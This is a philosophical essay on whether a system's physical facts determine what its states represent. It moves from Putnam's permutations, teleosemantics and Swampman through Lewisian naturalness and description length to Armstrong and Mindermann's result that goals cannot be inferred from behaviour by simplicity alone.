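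The more of its old vocabulary a role definition replaces with variables, the more easily it can be satisfied. Suppose that in the theory of pain we also replace "causes" with a variable, so that the theory says only that injury, x, y, wincing and sleeplessness stand in some relation with a certain pattern. Almost anything could then be x and y. Demopoulos and Friedman generalized this point in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, arguing that if we replace every term that isn't about observable things, the resulting Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory is right about what we observe and the world contains the right number of things.

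### Cats and cherries

Putnam gave an argument that applies even if we know the truth conditions of every sentence that someone uses. His example in *Reason, Truth and History* is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He gave "cat" and "mat" new references, which depend on the circumstances:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual.
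- If no cat is on a mat, the words refer to things that are never on one another, such as cherries and quarks.

The reinterpreted sentence is true in the first case because a cherry is on a tree, true in the second because a cat is on a mat, and false in the third. It is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as under its original interpretation. But the actual world is an example of the first case, so "cat" now refers to cherries in the actual world.

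This preserves the truth value of only one sentence. "A cat is purring" would now require a purring cherry. To preserve every sentence's truth value, we have to reinterpret all the words together. In the appendix to the same book, Putnam (1981) used permutations to prove that this is always possible. A permutation sends each thing to exactly one thing and leaves nothing out.

Suppose that the world contains only a cat called Tom, a mat and a cherry, and that Tom is on the mat. Our permutation sends Tom to the cherry, the cherry to the mat, and the mat to Tom. We then change what each word applies to accordingly:

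| Word | Usually applies to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | the cherry |
| "cat" | Tom | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | Tom |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | Tom and the mat, in that order | the cherry and Tom, in that order |

"A cat is on a mat" is still true, because "cat" applies to the cherry, "mat" applies to Tom, and "is on" applies to the cherry and Tom in that order. "A cherry is on a mat" is still false, because "cherry" applies to the mat, and "is on" doesn't apply to the mat and Tom in that order.

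The same reasoning works for any language of this kind and any permutation P. Under the new interpretation, a name that used to refer to x refers to P(x), and a predicate applies to P(x) exactly if it used to apply to x. "Tom is a cat" is therefore true exactly if it was true before. Relations work the same way, with pairs of things in place of single things. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed. Sentences built with "every" or "some" also keep their truth values, because the permutation covers everything in the world, so a predicate that applied to everything still does, and one that applied to something still does. Longer sentences are built from shorter ones in these ways, so they all keep their truth values.

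By choosing a permutation of objects for each possible world, Putnam could change what predicates refer to while keeping every sentence's truth value in every world. The only predicates whose reference stays the same are those that apply to everything or to nothing, such as "is identical to itself", because no permutation can affect them. His theorem therefore requires only that at least one predicate applies to some things but not to others in at least one possible world.

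Even a complete account of when each sentence is true doesn't determine what its words refer to. The consistency equation doesn't determine this either, because it contains only whole hypotheses and the probability of each input under each hypothesis. If we permute what the parts of the hypotheses refer to, each hypothesis remains true in the same circumstances, so an interpretation that solved the equation still solves it. The thermostat's states are too simple to have parts that refer to different things. But if a warehouse robot's states have one part that stands for a pallet and another that stands for being on a shelf, we can permute what they refer to without changing when any of the robot's beliefs are true.

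### Whether causation can limit the permutations

In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam attacked what he called metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of how anyone represents it, so that even the best possible theory could be false. He argued that we can always find an interpretation that makes a theory true if it is ideal in every other respect. A realist who says that the theory might still be false has to explain why that interpretation is wrong.

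The natural reply is that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word "cat". The right interpretation must preserve this causal connection, or perhaps some other natural relation between words and things, and most permutations do not.

Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'", he can reinterpret that sentence too. Under the permuted interpretation, "cats" refers to cherries, and "cause" refers to whatever relation cherries have to people's utterances when cats cause them. The added sentence is therefore still true, so it does not rule out the permuted interpretation.

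Lewis objected in 1984 that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. The causal theorist requires that words be causally connected to the things they refer to, not that an interpretation make the *sentence* about causation true. When someone sees Tom and says "There's a cat", the light that reaches their eyes and prompts the remark comes from Tom, not from the cherry. Reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change where the light came from.

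Putnam could ask in turn why causation should determine reference, rather than the relation that "causation" refers to under the permuted interpretation. He could add that the causal theorist can't state the answer without assuming that the word "causation" already has a definite reference. This is true, but it applies to any explanation, since all explanations use words. A theory of digestion can explain what stomachs do without first showing that the word "stomach" refers to stomachs. Putnam can fairly ask the causal theorist to explain why causation matters for reference, but not to do so without using any words that refer.

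Van Fraassen called Putnam's argument "clearly right" but thought it unclear what it is right about. He argued that it no longer seems paradoxical once we consider who uses a language and how. Raatikainen reports that most philosophers have found Putnam's original arguments against realism unconvincing. Neither response is an objection to the mathematics of the permutations.

The physical facts about a robot or a frog include what causes its states, as well as the circumstances in which its sentences or beliefs are true. So even if the permutation argument shows that truth conditions leave reference open, it doesn't show that all the physical facts together do. But when a cat causes someone to say "cat", so do the side of the cat that faces them, the light it reflects, and the image on their retinas. Anyone who uses causation to determine what the word refers to still has to explain why the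 word refers to the cat and not to one of these other causes.

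## Whether environment and history fix what states are about

Many philosophers think that what a state is about depends partly on what lies outside the system. In 1975, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and wells, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth who matches him cell for cell. (An exact match is impossible because human bodies are mostly water, but the example doesn't depend on what their cells contain.) If someone secretly gave Oscar a glass of XYZ and he thought "this is water", he would be wrong, but his double would be right to think the same words about the same glass. Their thoughts therefore differ in content, although their brains don't differ in any relevant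 way.

If both men were thinking only of a clear, drinkable liquid, neither would be making a mistake, but then a substitute could never fool anyone who was unable to detect it. Philosophers who explain content by biological function mostly side with Putnam, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. They accept that two beings who are identical from the skin inwards can differ in what their states refer to.

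Adding the environment to the physical facts is not enough to fix what a thought is about. Oscar's thought, like someone's use of the word "cat", has many causes, and we need a rule that picks out one of them.

### How a state can be wrong

The simplest rule is that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose a farmer has a brain state that usually occurs when she sees a cow, and one dark night a horse sets it off. She seems to have mistaken a horse for a cow, but under this rule the state is about "cow or horse on a dark night", so it was correct. Every other apparent mistake would add its own cause to the state's content in the same way. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a series of alternatives joined by "or".

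Choosing the cause that correlates best with the state doesn't help. If cows set off the state 95 times out of 100 and horses the other 5, the probability that a cow is present, given the state, is 0.95. The probability that a cow or a horse is present is 1. In general, as Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out,

P(A or B | state) ≥ P(A | state),

so the longer list never does worse. The image on the farmer's retinas also correlates with the state better than cows do. Philosophers call the choice between near and distant causes the distality problem, and Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on probabilities.

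Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that a cow is present only if, given the state and the background conditions, the probability of a cow is 1. A ringing doorbell normally carries the information that someone is pressing the button, but not if a short circuit made it ring. Information in this sense can't be false, so to explain misrepresentation, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. A state can fail to perform its function, so if the farmer's state has the function of indicating cows, it misrepresents the horse.

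Dretske saw that functions can be ambiguous too. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions seem fair, since the magnets indicate the mud by indicating the field.

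Dretske's solution was to require learning. The farmer could learn to recognise cows by their smell, bells or hoofprints, and no fixed list covers all the signs she could learn to use, but they all have the cow in common. However, this solution leaves out innate senses, which presumably can also be wrong. Fodor objected that an appeal to learning needs a sharp line between when a state is still acquiring its content and when it can be mistaken, and he doubted that there is one.

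### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He noticed that horses set off the farmer's state only because they look like cows in the dark. Horses wouldn't set it off if cows didn't, but cows would still set it off if better lighting stopped horses from doing so. Fodor's rule is that a state is about the cause that its other causes depend on, as long as that cause doesn't depend on them. The dependence holds between laws, or what *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* calls "nomic relations", so the farmer's past doesn't matter.

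It is less clear why the dependence should hold. If the farmer lost the ability to recognise the shape of a cow, cows and horses would both stop setting off her state, as Fodor requires. But if breeders changed the shape of every cow, cows would stop setting it off, while horses on dark nights still would. Fodor needs a reason to count only the first kind of change. Replying that the farmer uses the state to keep track of cows, and so would soon stop applying it to the old shape, assumes the content that the rule was supposed to explain.

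Fodor could reply that the dependence only has to hold, whatever explains it. Then we have to check that it does. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor must consider whether the laws governing actual thinkers depend on one another in this way, and can't restrict himself to hypothetical cases that meet his conditions.

### Selection for a use or for a response

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used natural selection to explain how a state can misrepresent the world. A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A damaged heart keeps this function even if it can no longer pump. Similarly, a state can have a content even when that content is false.

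In Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on whatever uses the state. The content is the condition that had to hold for the user's responses to the state to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve them. For example, when a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It can mean this even if many splashes are false alarms, because splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile.

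Neander instead considered how the state arises. On her account, a sensory state is about whatever its sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Selection can only favour sensitivities that some ancestors had, so an animal's eyes can't have the function of responding to a property that never affected its ancestors' eyes. Eyes also respond to light, but Neander excluded light from the content because responding to light is a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

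Paul Pietroski invented a story in which these theories disagree. Creatures called kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every day to see the red sun, which keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection preserves the mutation only because it helps kimus avoid snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorfs in this direction, and on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski found Millikan's answer absurd, since a kimu might never have met a snorf and would willingly approach a crowd of them to see a red flag. Shea gives little weight to such intuitions. He suspects that we imagine the kimus consciously seeing red, and says that without this assumption it is an open question what the state means.

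Even theories that rely on sensory functions can disagree about what a state is about. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, contrasts Neander's rule with one on which a state is about whatever it has the function of covarying with. In an example of Shea's, a patch of light on the ground triggers a state in a frog, and prey usually lands there shortly afterwards. The state covaries with the prey but isn't caused by it.

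### The frog and the pellet

The usual test case is a frog that catches flies. In the simplified version that Shea uses, a cell in the frog's retina fires when something small and dark moves at a particular place, and the frog's tongue then darts to that place. The frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a thin wire. The cell's firing could mean that there is a fly there, that there is food there, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing there. These contents are true of different things:

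| What moves past the frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nutritious fly | True | True | True |
| A small, dark, edible moth | False | True | True |
| A fly with no nutritional value | True | False | True |
| A pellet | False | False | True |

The four theories handle the frog as follows:

| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Undecided | The frog has one way of detecting flies, and it detects them by detecting small, dark, moving things. |
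| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing | Flies set off the state only because they are small, dark and moving. |
| Millikan | Food | Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it fed them. |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | The frog's eyes are sensitive to these features and not to nutritional value. |

None of them gives the answer "fly". Manolo Martínez defends that answer, arguing that flies are the natural kind that explains why being small and dark so often goes with being nutritious. Nicholas Agar includes everything that contributed to selection, so on his view the state means "small, dark, moving frog food".

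Some facts about selection narrow the choice, because properties that always occur together can still have different effects. Elliott Sober described a toy that lets small balls fall through its holes and holds back large ones. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because of their size. Fodor argued that if every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's habitat were a fly, and vice versa, selection for catching one would equally be selection for catching the other. But eating flies kept frogs alive because flies are nutritious, not because they are dark.

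The dark colour did help to trigger the snap, though, and without the snap there would have been no meal. Neander described a similar causal chain in antelopes. Suppose a new shape of haemoglobin lets the animals take up more oxygen. They can then move to higher ground, where they find better pasture and so have more offspring. Each of these effects helps selection favour the new shape, and any of them could be called its function.

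A complete history of frogs would therefore show that small, dark, moving things triggered the snap and that food made it worthwhile. Millikan and Neander can agree on this history and still disagree about which of the two facts determines the content, because they use different rules for assigning content. No discovery about the frog's ancestors would settle that disagreement.

Neander defended her rule by appealing to the science of vision, which aims to explain how an animal picks out its prey. According to that science, the brain usually represents an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper. Shea replies that he instead wants to explain why an animal's behaviour succeeds or fails. If a toad starves in a place full of inedible dark specks, saying that it correctly represented every speck does little to explain what went wrong. I think both positions are reasonable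 for the explanations they serve. But if each explanation calls for a different content, then what the animal's state is about depends partly on what we want to explain.

Millikan's rule also risks making the content too detailed. Snapping at a fly didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "healthy food with no crow around". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes received no signals about disease or crows. But a dark speck raises the probability of healthy food as well as of food in general, so it isn't obvious why only the simpler condition belongs in the content.

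### Shea's task functions

Shea's account uses both the frog's sensitivity to its surroundings and the success of its behaviour. He starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Such an outcome is a task function if natural selection or learning has stabilised it, or if producing it has helped the system to survive. A designer's intentions can also supply a task function. The system can exploit relations between its internal states and the world, such as correlations. On his account, a state's content is given by the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

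Catching flies at a particular place is one of the frog's task functions. The cell's firing correlates with a pattern on the retina, but this helps explain the catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly. The correlation with the fly explains the catch directly, so the content concerns the fly, not the retina. Each cell's content also includes a location, because different cells direct the tongue to different places. Shea prefers "fly" to "object worth eating" because the frog uses other mechanisms to catch other prey, and giving all these mechanisms the same content would hide how they differ.

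Shea's rule also excludes some objects that are more informative than the right one. A rainforest frog might find pools to spawn in by the look and smell of pitcher plants, because nearly all the small pools in its habitat are in these plants. The plants explain the pattern in what the frog senses. But the frog would spawn just as successfully in a pool without a plant, so Shea concludes that it represents water.

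Some indeterminacy remains. Shea can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", since both explain the frog's success and correlate with the cell's firing. He also can't say whether "fly" covers only one order of insects or other flying invertebrates too. He loosely describes the content as "flyish". He leaves open whether the state has several closely related contents or one content that our words are too precise to capture, and he thinks we should expect such looseness in a simple system.

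What states are about is less indeterminate in more complicated systems. People and many animals can compare the sizes of two groups without counting, and they use the same internal states for many kinds of object. Total surface area might explain their success with one kind, but only number explains their success with all of them. How we interpret one state also limits how we can interpret others. Shea discusses a brain area that, depending on the task, judges either the colour or the movement of dots on a screen. One of its states could mean that most of the dots are red or that red covers the largest area. Another could mean that the reward depends on the number of dots of each colour or on the area each colour covers. Either reading of the first state is acceptable, but only with the matching reading of the second. Like Putnam's permutations, these alternatives reinterpret the whole system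 at once, but only a few of them are acceptable.

Shea's account would also rule out some interpretations of the coin counter that places bets. Suppose its owners kept it because it made money on an even mix of coins with a 0.8 or 0.2 chance of heads, which is the mix that the interpretation with p = 0.8 assumes. This history supports that interpretation over the one with p = 0.6. But it doesn't show whether state 2 means that a heads bias is 94% likely or simply that the coin is biased towards heads, because the bets would have made the same money in both cases.

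Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think Shea counts too many systems as having representations, because even a plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness produces a robust outcome. Frances Egan raised a more general doubt in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, writing that no existing informational or teleological theory gives mental representations content as precise as we usually assume it to be.

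### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett used a drinks machine to show how content could change without any change inside a system. The machine's coin detector, which he called a "two-bitser", goes into state Q when it accepts a US quarter. It sometimes accepts a worthless metal disc, which counts as a mistake because its makers and owners want quarters. Someone then ships the detector to Panama, whose quarter-balboas American mints had made from the same stock as US quarters. Standard machines couldn't tell the two coins apart, so both still put the detector into Q. But in Panama, this is correct for a quarter-balboa and a mistake for a US quarter.

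For Dennett, as for Millikan, what state Q means depends on why the detector is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, state Q correctly identifies the first one it receives. If the detector arrived by accident, state Q means nothing when it receives the first one, and acquires its new content only when someone notices that the detector is useful and keeps it for that reason. This need not happen at an exact moment. Dennett thought that any remaining question about what state Q really means has no answer.

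Fodor thought that a machine's states get their content from the people who use it, whereas our thoughts have content of their own. In reply, Dennett imagined someone who builds a robot to protect her body while she sleeps until the 25th century. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances. On Fodor's view, its states still have only derived content. But people evolved to preserve genes, much as the robot was built to protect her body, so our content would be derived too, from a process that doesn't think. Dennett concluded that when our evolutionary history supports two readings of a brain state equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

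Dretske accepted that the robot could acquire content of its own, but only by learning after it was built. His disagreement with Dennett is therefore partly about which period of a system's history matters.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would respond to every input as Davidson would, so the two have the same canonical structure and the same consistent interpretations. But according to Millikan and Neander, Swampman's brain has no functions and he has no thoughts. Davidson's own theory, which relied on a person's history but not on functions, also implied that Swampman has no thoughts.

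Most people find this hard to believe, and some philosophers have tried to avoid it by defining functions without appealing to the past. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart and brain would then have functions straight away.

Millikan and Neander accepted the consequence and argued that our intuition is mistaken. Water is H₂O, so there can't be water without H₂O, but in 1700 it was natural to think there could be. They said the hidden nature of thought could likewise turn out to lie in its history. Shea objects that this doesn't explain why content should depend on history. If Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall exactly as Davidson would, so not everything that is true of people depends on their belonging to a species with a certain past.

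In a different reply, David Papineau takes his theory to describe what thoughts are in the actual world, where no Swampmen exist, so he can allow that a Swampman would have thoughts. Peter Schulte answers that if a being without any history could have thoughts, then thoughts can't simply be states with a certain history.

Shea limits his claim to simple systems, and argues that without history they have no standard of success. Suppose lightning produces a machine called Catcher, which reliably catches moving objects, and another called Misser, which reliably brushes them with the edge of its hand. If an accident then made Catcher behave like Misser, nothing about its present behaviour would settle whether it had begun to misjudge where objects are or was now succeeding at something else. But if catching had benefited it in the past, we could say that it was now making mistakes. Even a brief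 period of learning from falling objects would be enough history.

Nanay could answer that catching would benefit the machine in future and brushing would not. Shea prefers past benefit because in nature it occurs together with robust behaviour and the internal states that produce it. He thinks explanations by content work because these features occur together. This is a good reason for biologists to define content historically, but a weaker reason to deny that Swampman is thinking about the swamp. Shea allows that a swamp human might have thoughts from the start, because of consciousness or the greater complexity of a human mind.

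### Whether wide facts are part of the implementation

Two coin detectors from the same production line can have the same implementation even if one is in Ohio and the other is in Panama. If their states differ in content, the implementation doesn't determine that content. The physical facts as a whole, including the detectors' surroundings and past, may still determine it, but this is a different claim, and no one could confirm it by examining only the detector. If the shipping records were destroyed and everyone involved had died, even someone who could examine everything in Panama might be unable to find out which coins the detector there was for.

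Content of this kind also doesn't affect what the detector does next. Given the same coin, both detectors accept it, but the owner may or may not be able to spend it locally, depending on where the detector is. This is why Shea uses content to explain success and failure instead of movements.

A system's internal structure still limits what its environment and history can make its states represent. The frog can represent flies at many places because it has many cells, each with its own effect on the tongue. With only one of these cells, it couldn't represent flies at all those places, whatever its ancestors had eaten. The frog's surroundings and evolutionary past would also help to choose the list of environmental states that the good regulator theorem starts from, but both include flies, food and small dark things, so they don't settle which of these should be on the list.

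They also include every combination of these, such as "fly or pellet" and "fly seen by a frog". Millikan and Shea both exclude arbitrary combinations, arguing that such properties are poor candidates for causal explanations. So even given the frog's whole history, they also rely on a distinction between natural and contrived properties.

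## Ranking interpretations by simplicity, naturalness and cost

Lewis used the distinction between natural and contrived properties to rank interpretations. He thought that even if many interpretations fit a system, one may be better than the rest for reasons that don't depend on who is interpreting. Others have proposed ranking interpretations by how rational they make the system, how much they shorten a description of what it does, or how much computation it takes to apply them.

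### Natural kinds of things

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that most things and classes are miscellaneous. One of his examples is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Only a few classes have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences between things, and Lewis thought these were the most eligible for our words to refer to. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, but made eligibility a matter of degree. Silver things form a better class than metal things, and green things a worse one. Grue things are worse still. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards.)

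Lewis left physics to discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to them. The chain to cats is long, but Putnam's new meaning for "cat" requires a longer one because its definition also involves cherries, mats and trees.

An interpretation must make most of what people say true as well as assign natural referents to their words, and Lewis let these two aims trade off against each other. People can therefore refer to unnatural things, such as grue things or the object Lewis had just mentioned that included his shoe. He admitted that the terms of the trade are vague. In a footnote, he considered Quine's suggestion that "rabbit" might refer to brief stages of rabbits or to undetached parts of them, and he thought these were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. This is a large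 concession if the goal is to determine someone's ontology, because the three readings differ over what kinds of things it contains.

Another problem is that Lewis's measure seems to favour interpreting the frog as representing small, dark, moving things rather than flies. Biologists would call flies a natural kind, since flies share an ancestry and an anatomy. But one can define "small, dark, moving thing" from size, reflected light and motion, which are much closer to physics.

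Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, discusses a stranger case from the philosopher Robert Williams. Logicians have shown that any consistent theory of the usual kind is true of the whole numbers if one reinterprets its words suitably. The definition of "cat" then uses only arithmetic and the theory itself, so its length doesn't depend on how many steps lead from particles to cats. In a world like ours but with many more layers of physics, the definition that starts from particles could be longer than the numerical one, and the measure would then favor the numerical interpretation. When people there said "cat", they would be referring to numbers. Hardly anyone would accept this, so either the measure is wrong or it needs a further restriction.

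Philosophers dispute whether Lewis himself relied so heavily on naturalness. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, reports that Wolfgang Schwarz considers the reading that he did a misinterpretation. Lewis did say that he was discussing language only because Putnam had, and that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires.

### The most rational reading

Lewis (1974) required an interpreter of Karl to ascribe to him the beliefs he ought to have, given his evidence, and desires that make sense of what he does. Williams builds on this approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He starts with perception, where he thinks function is enough to fix content. On his view, the bend of a thermostat's strip represents a range of room temperatures because its function is to respond to them.

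Beliefs need a different treatment because they can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. In Williams's example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls. He holds that the correct interpretation of an agent's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does.

Suppose Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing it is a tomato and wanting a tomato, or as believing it is a lump of mud and wanting mud. Both readings explain why she reaches for it, but Williams's rule counts against the second because nothing she sees would justify a belief in mud. The rule also counts against readings that involve grue. If all the emeralds she has seen were green, she has good reason to expect the next one to be green, and less reason to expect it to be grue. Williams can therefore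 explain why human concepts tend to pick out natural properties, whereas Lewis made this a separate requirement.

The explanation needs facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. Williams calls these normative facts a new ingredient, beyond physical fields and forces. Two physically identical people would have the same beliefs, as long as the same norms apply to both. But someone who knew only the physics would not know which interpretation was the most rational.

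It is also unclear which norms apply to a frog or a robot. Williams notes that his theory could make predictions about an alien only if we had an account of alien rationality, which we don't. Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. The two standards can disagree. If someone has switched the labels in a shop, a customer can rationally believe that a jar contains sugar, but can know only that its label says so.

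Both standards rank Quine's readings equally. Anyone who has good evidence that a rabbit is in the garden has equally good evidence that a stage of a rabbit is there.

### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared beliefs to patterns in a printed image. Each image has 900 dots in ten rows, and the basic design alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. He added random errors to the design in different amounts. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than such a list, whether or not anyone has found it.

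If nine dots are wrong, one can describe the design and then give the positions of the exceptions, which takes only 90 bits at ten bits per position. If 225 dots are wrong, their positions would take 2,250 bits, more than the full list. But a more efficient code needs only about 730 bits for the same information, so the pattern is still real. When half the dots are wrong, the design no longer helps.

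This test rules out attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern, because that description is no shorter than saying the lectern will stay where it is. For a person, attributing beliefs and desires makes prediction much simpler. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, but nobody could work this out by following every photon and nerve signal.

Dennett also showed how a description can introduce new kinds of things. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. No cell moves, but a five-cell shape called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Described in terms of gliders, the grid contains objects that travel and persist while their cells change. With enough gliders and other shapes, one can build a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised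 it as a chess player could predict the grid's behaviour by looking for a good move, without calculating the states of trillions of cells.

But two patterns can both be real. Dennett imagined Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich by betting on their predictions. They might also interpret Ella's behavior differently and have equally good records, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Whatever she does, whoever is wrong can count it as one of the errors he had allowed for. Dennett thought that no deeper fact need make either of them right about Ella's beliefs. He rejected Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales, because Celsius and Fahrenheit never lead to different predictions.

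Fodor would have looked inside Ella's brain for structures that match one set of beliefs more exactly than her behaviour does. Dennett replied that behaviour can be orderly without such structures, as a statistical effect of many small processes. The structures therefore need not exist, but if a system has them, they are among the physical facts and could favour one interpretation.

### Description length

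Dennett left it to the observer to weigh a pattern's simplicity against its errors. One can instead compare patterns by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a pattern plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose Jones's pattern gets 25% of 900 dots wrong and Brown's gets 5% wrong. The corrections take about 730 bits for Jones's pattern and 260 for Brown's, so Brown's has the shorter description length if stating it takes less than about 470 bits more than stating Jones's.

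The most general version of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It excludes nearly all of Putnam's permutations. A thousand objects have about 2⁸⁵²⁹ permutations, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so all but a minuscule fraction of the permutations require programs of at least 1,000 bits.

The length of a program depends on its language. If K_L(x) and K_M(x) are the complexities of x in languages L and M, then

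|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c is the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between the languages. Suppose that c is 200 and two readings score as follows:

| Reading | Bits in language L | Bits in language M |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Second | 1,040 | 1,100 |

The first reading scores better in L, and the second scores better in M. Changing the language can shift each score by up to c, so the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the lead is greater than 2c, or 400 bits in this example. For any given lead, one can design a language that reverses it.

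In a large system, one interpretation may need so many fewer corrections than another that it would rank higher in any ordinary language. This supports McCarthy's comparison with a cryptogram, but it doesn't help us choose between rabbits and rabbit stages. We can turn one interpretation into the other by replacing "a rabbit is there" with "a stage of a rabbit is there" throughout. This rule has a fixed length, so the two scores can never differ by more than a fixed amount, however large the brain. A language that has a short word for rabbit stages and defines rabbits in terms of them may reverse the ranking.

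There is also no general way to be sure of having found the shortest description. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) explain that some of the programs one would have to try never stop, and that these can't be distinguished from programs that stop after a very long time. So even if description length determined a single best interpretation, it might be impossible to find.

### A waterfall that plays chess

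A short description can still take an enormous amount of computing to use. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses this point to answer the argument that a waterfall can compute anything. Suppose the laws of physics take each starting state of a waterfall to a different final state. If we label each starting state with a chess position and its final state with a good move in that position, the waterfall plays chess under those labels.

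But someone has to find the good moves before writing the labels. To use the waterfall, a player would need a program that translates a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and the final state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for every program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory but no waterfall. He can't prove it, since a proof would require details of the physics and of how the program represents the states. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, and this doesn't depend on the observer.

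Aaronson argues that if we choose a representation of the waterfall's states that already includes the good moves, we are no longer dealing only with a waterfall. The representation hides the work of finding those moves, just as writing every number as a list of its prime factors would hide the work of factoring.

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare how hard problems are. They ask whether a program with access to a solver for one problem can solve another. If the program has enough time to solve the second problem by itself, it can ignore the solver, and the comparison is uninformative. So they restrict the program, for example by giving it very little working memory. Aaronson concludes that we can meaningfully call two computations equivalent only if the translation between them uses too little computing power to solve the problems itself.

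This standard works best for problems that can grow without limit, such as chess on ever larger boards. The ordinary board has a fixed number of positions, so in theory even a complete list of good moves takes only a fixed amount of work. A particular brain has a fixed size too. Aaronson answers that results about growing problems usually explain fixed cases as well, although nothing guarantees this.

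The argument rules out any reading whose map performs the computation credited to the system, including Putnam's reading of his rock. It doesn't help us choose between two readings whose maps both take little computing. In Shagrir's gate, we get AND by comparing each voltage with 5 volts and OR by comparing it with 2.5, and neither comparison performs the gate's computation. Measuring the computing needed for decoding helps even less in working out what a state represents. Once we know whether the frog's cell is firing, writing "fly" takes no more computing than writing "small, dark, moving thing". Encrypted programs raise the opposite difficulty, since they do real computation but take a lot of computing to decode without the key.

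### When the simplest reading is wrong

Ranking interpretations by simplicity can fail even if an interpreter knows what a system would do in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how to infer what people want from what they do. The paper represents a person's goals by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the person's way of pursuing those goals by a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour π if p(R) = π.

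Suppose that a delivery robot covers its parcels when its barometer reads low and leaves them uncovered when it reads high. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To keep its parcels dry and not use the cover needlessly | It chooses the best action. |
| The opposite | It chooses the worst action. |
| Nothing | It uses the cover at low readings only, whatever it wants. |
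| To use the cover at low readings and only then | It chooses the best action. |

The second pair comes from the first by reversing both the goal and the planner. If we define −p by −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

This adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

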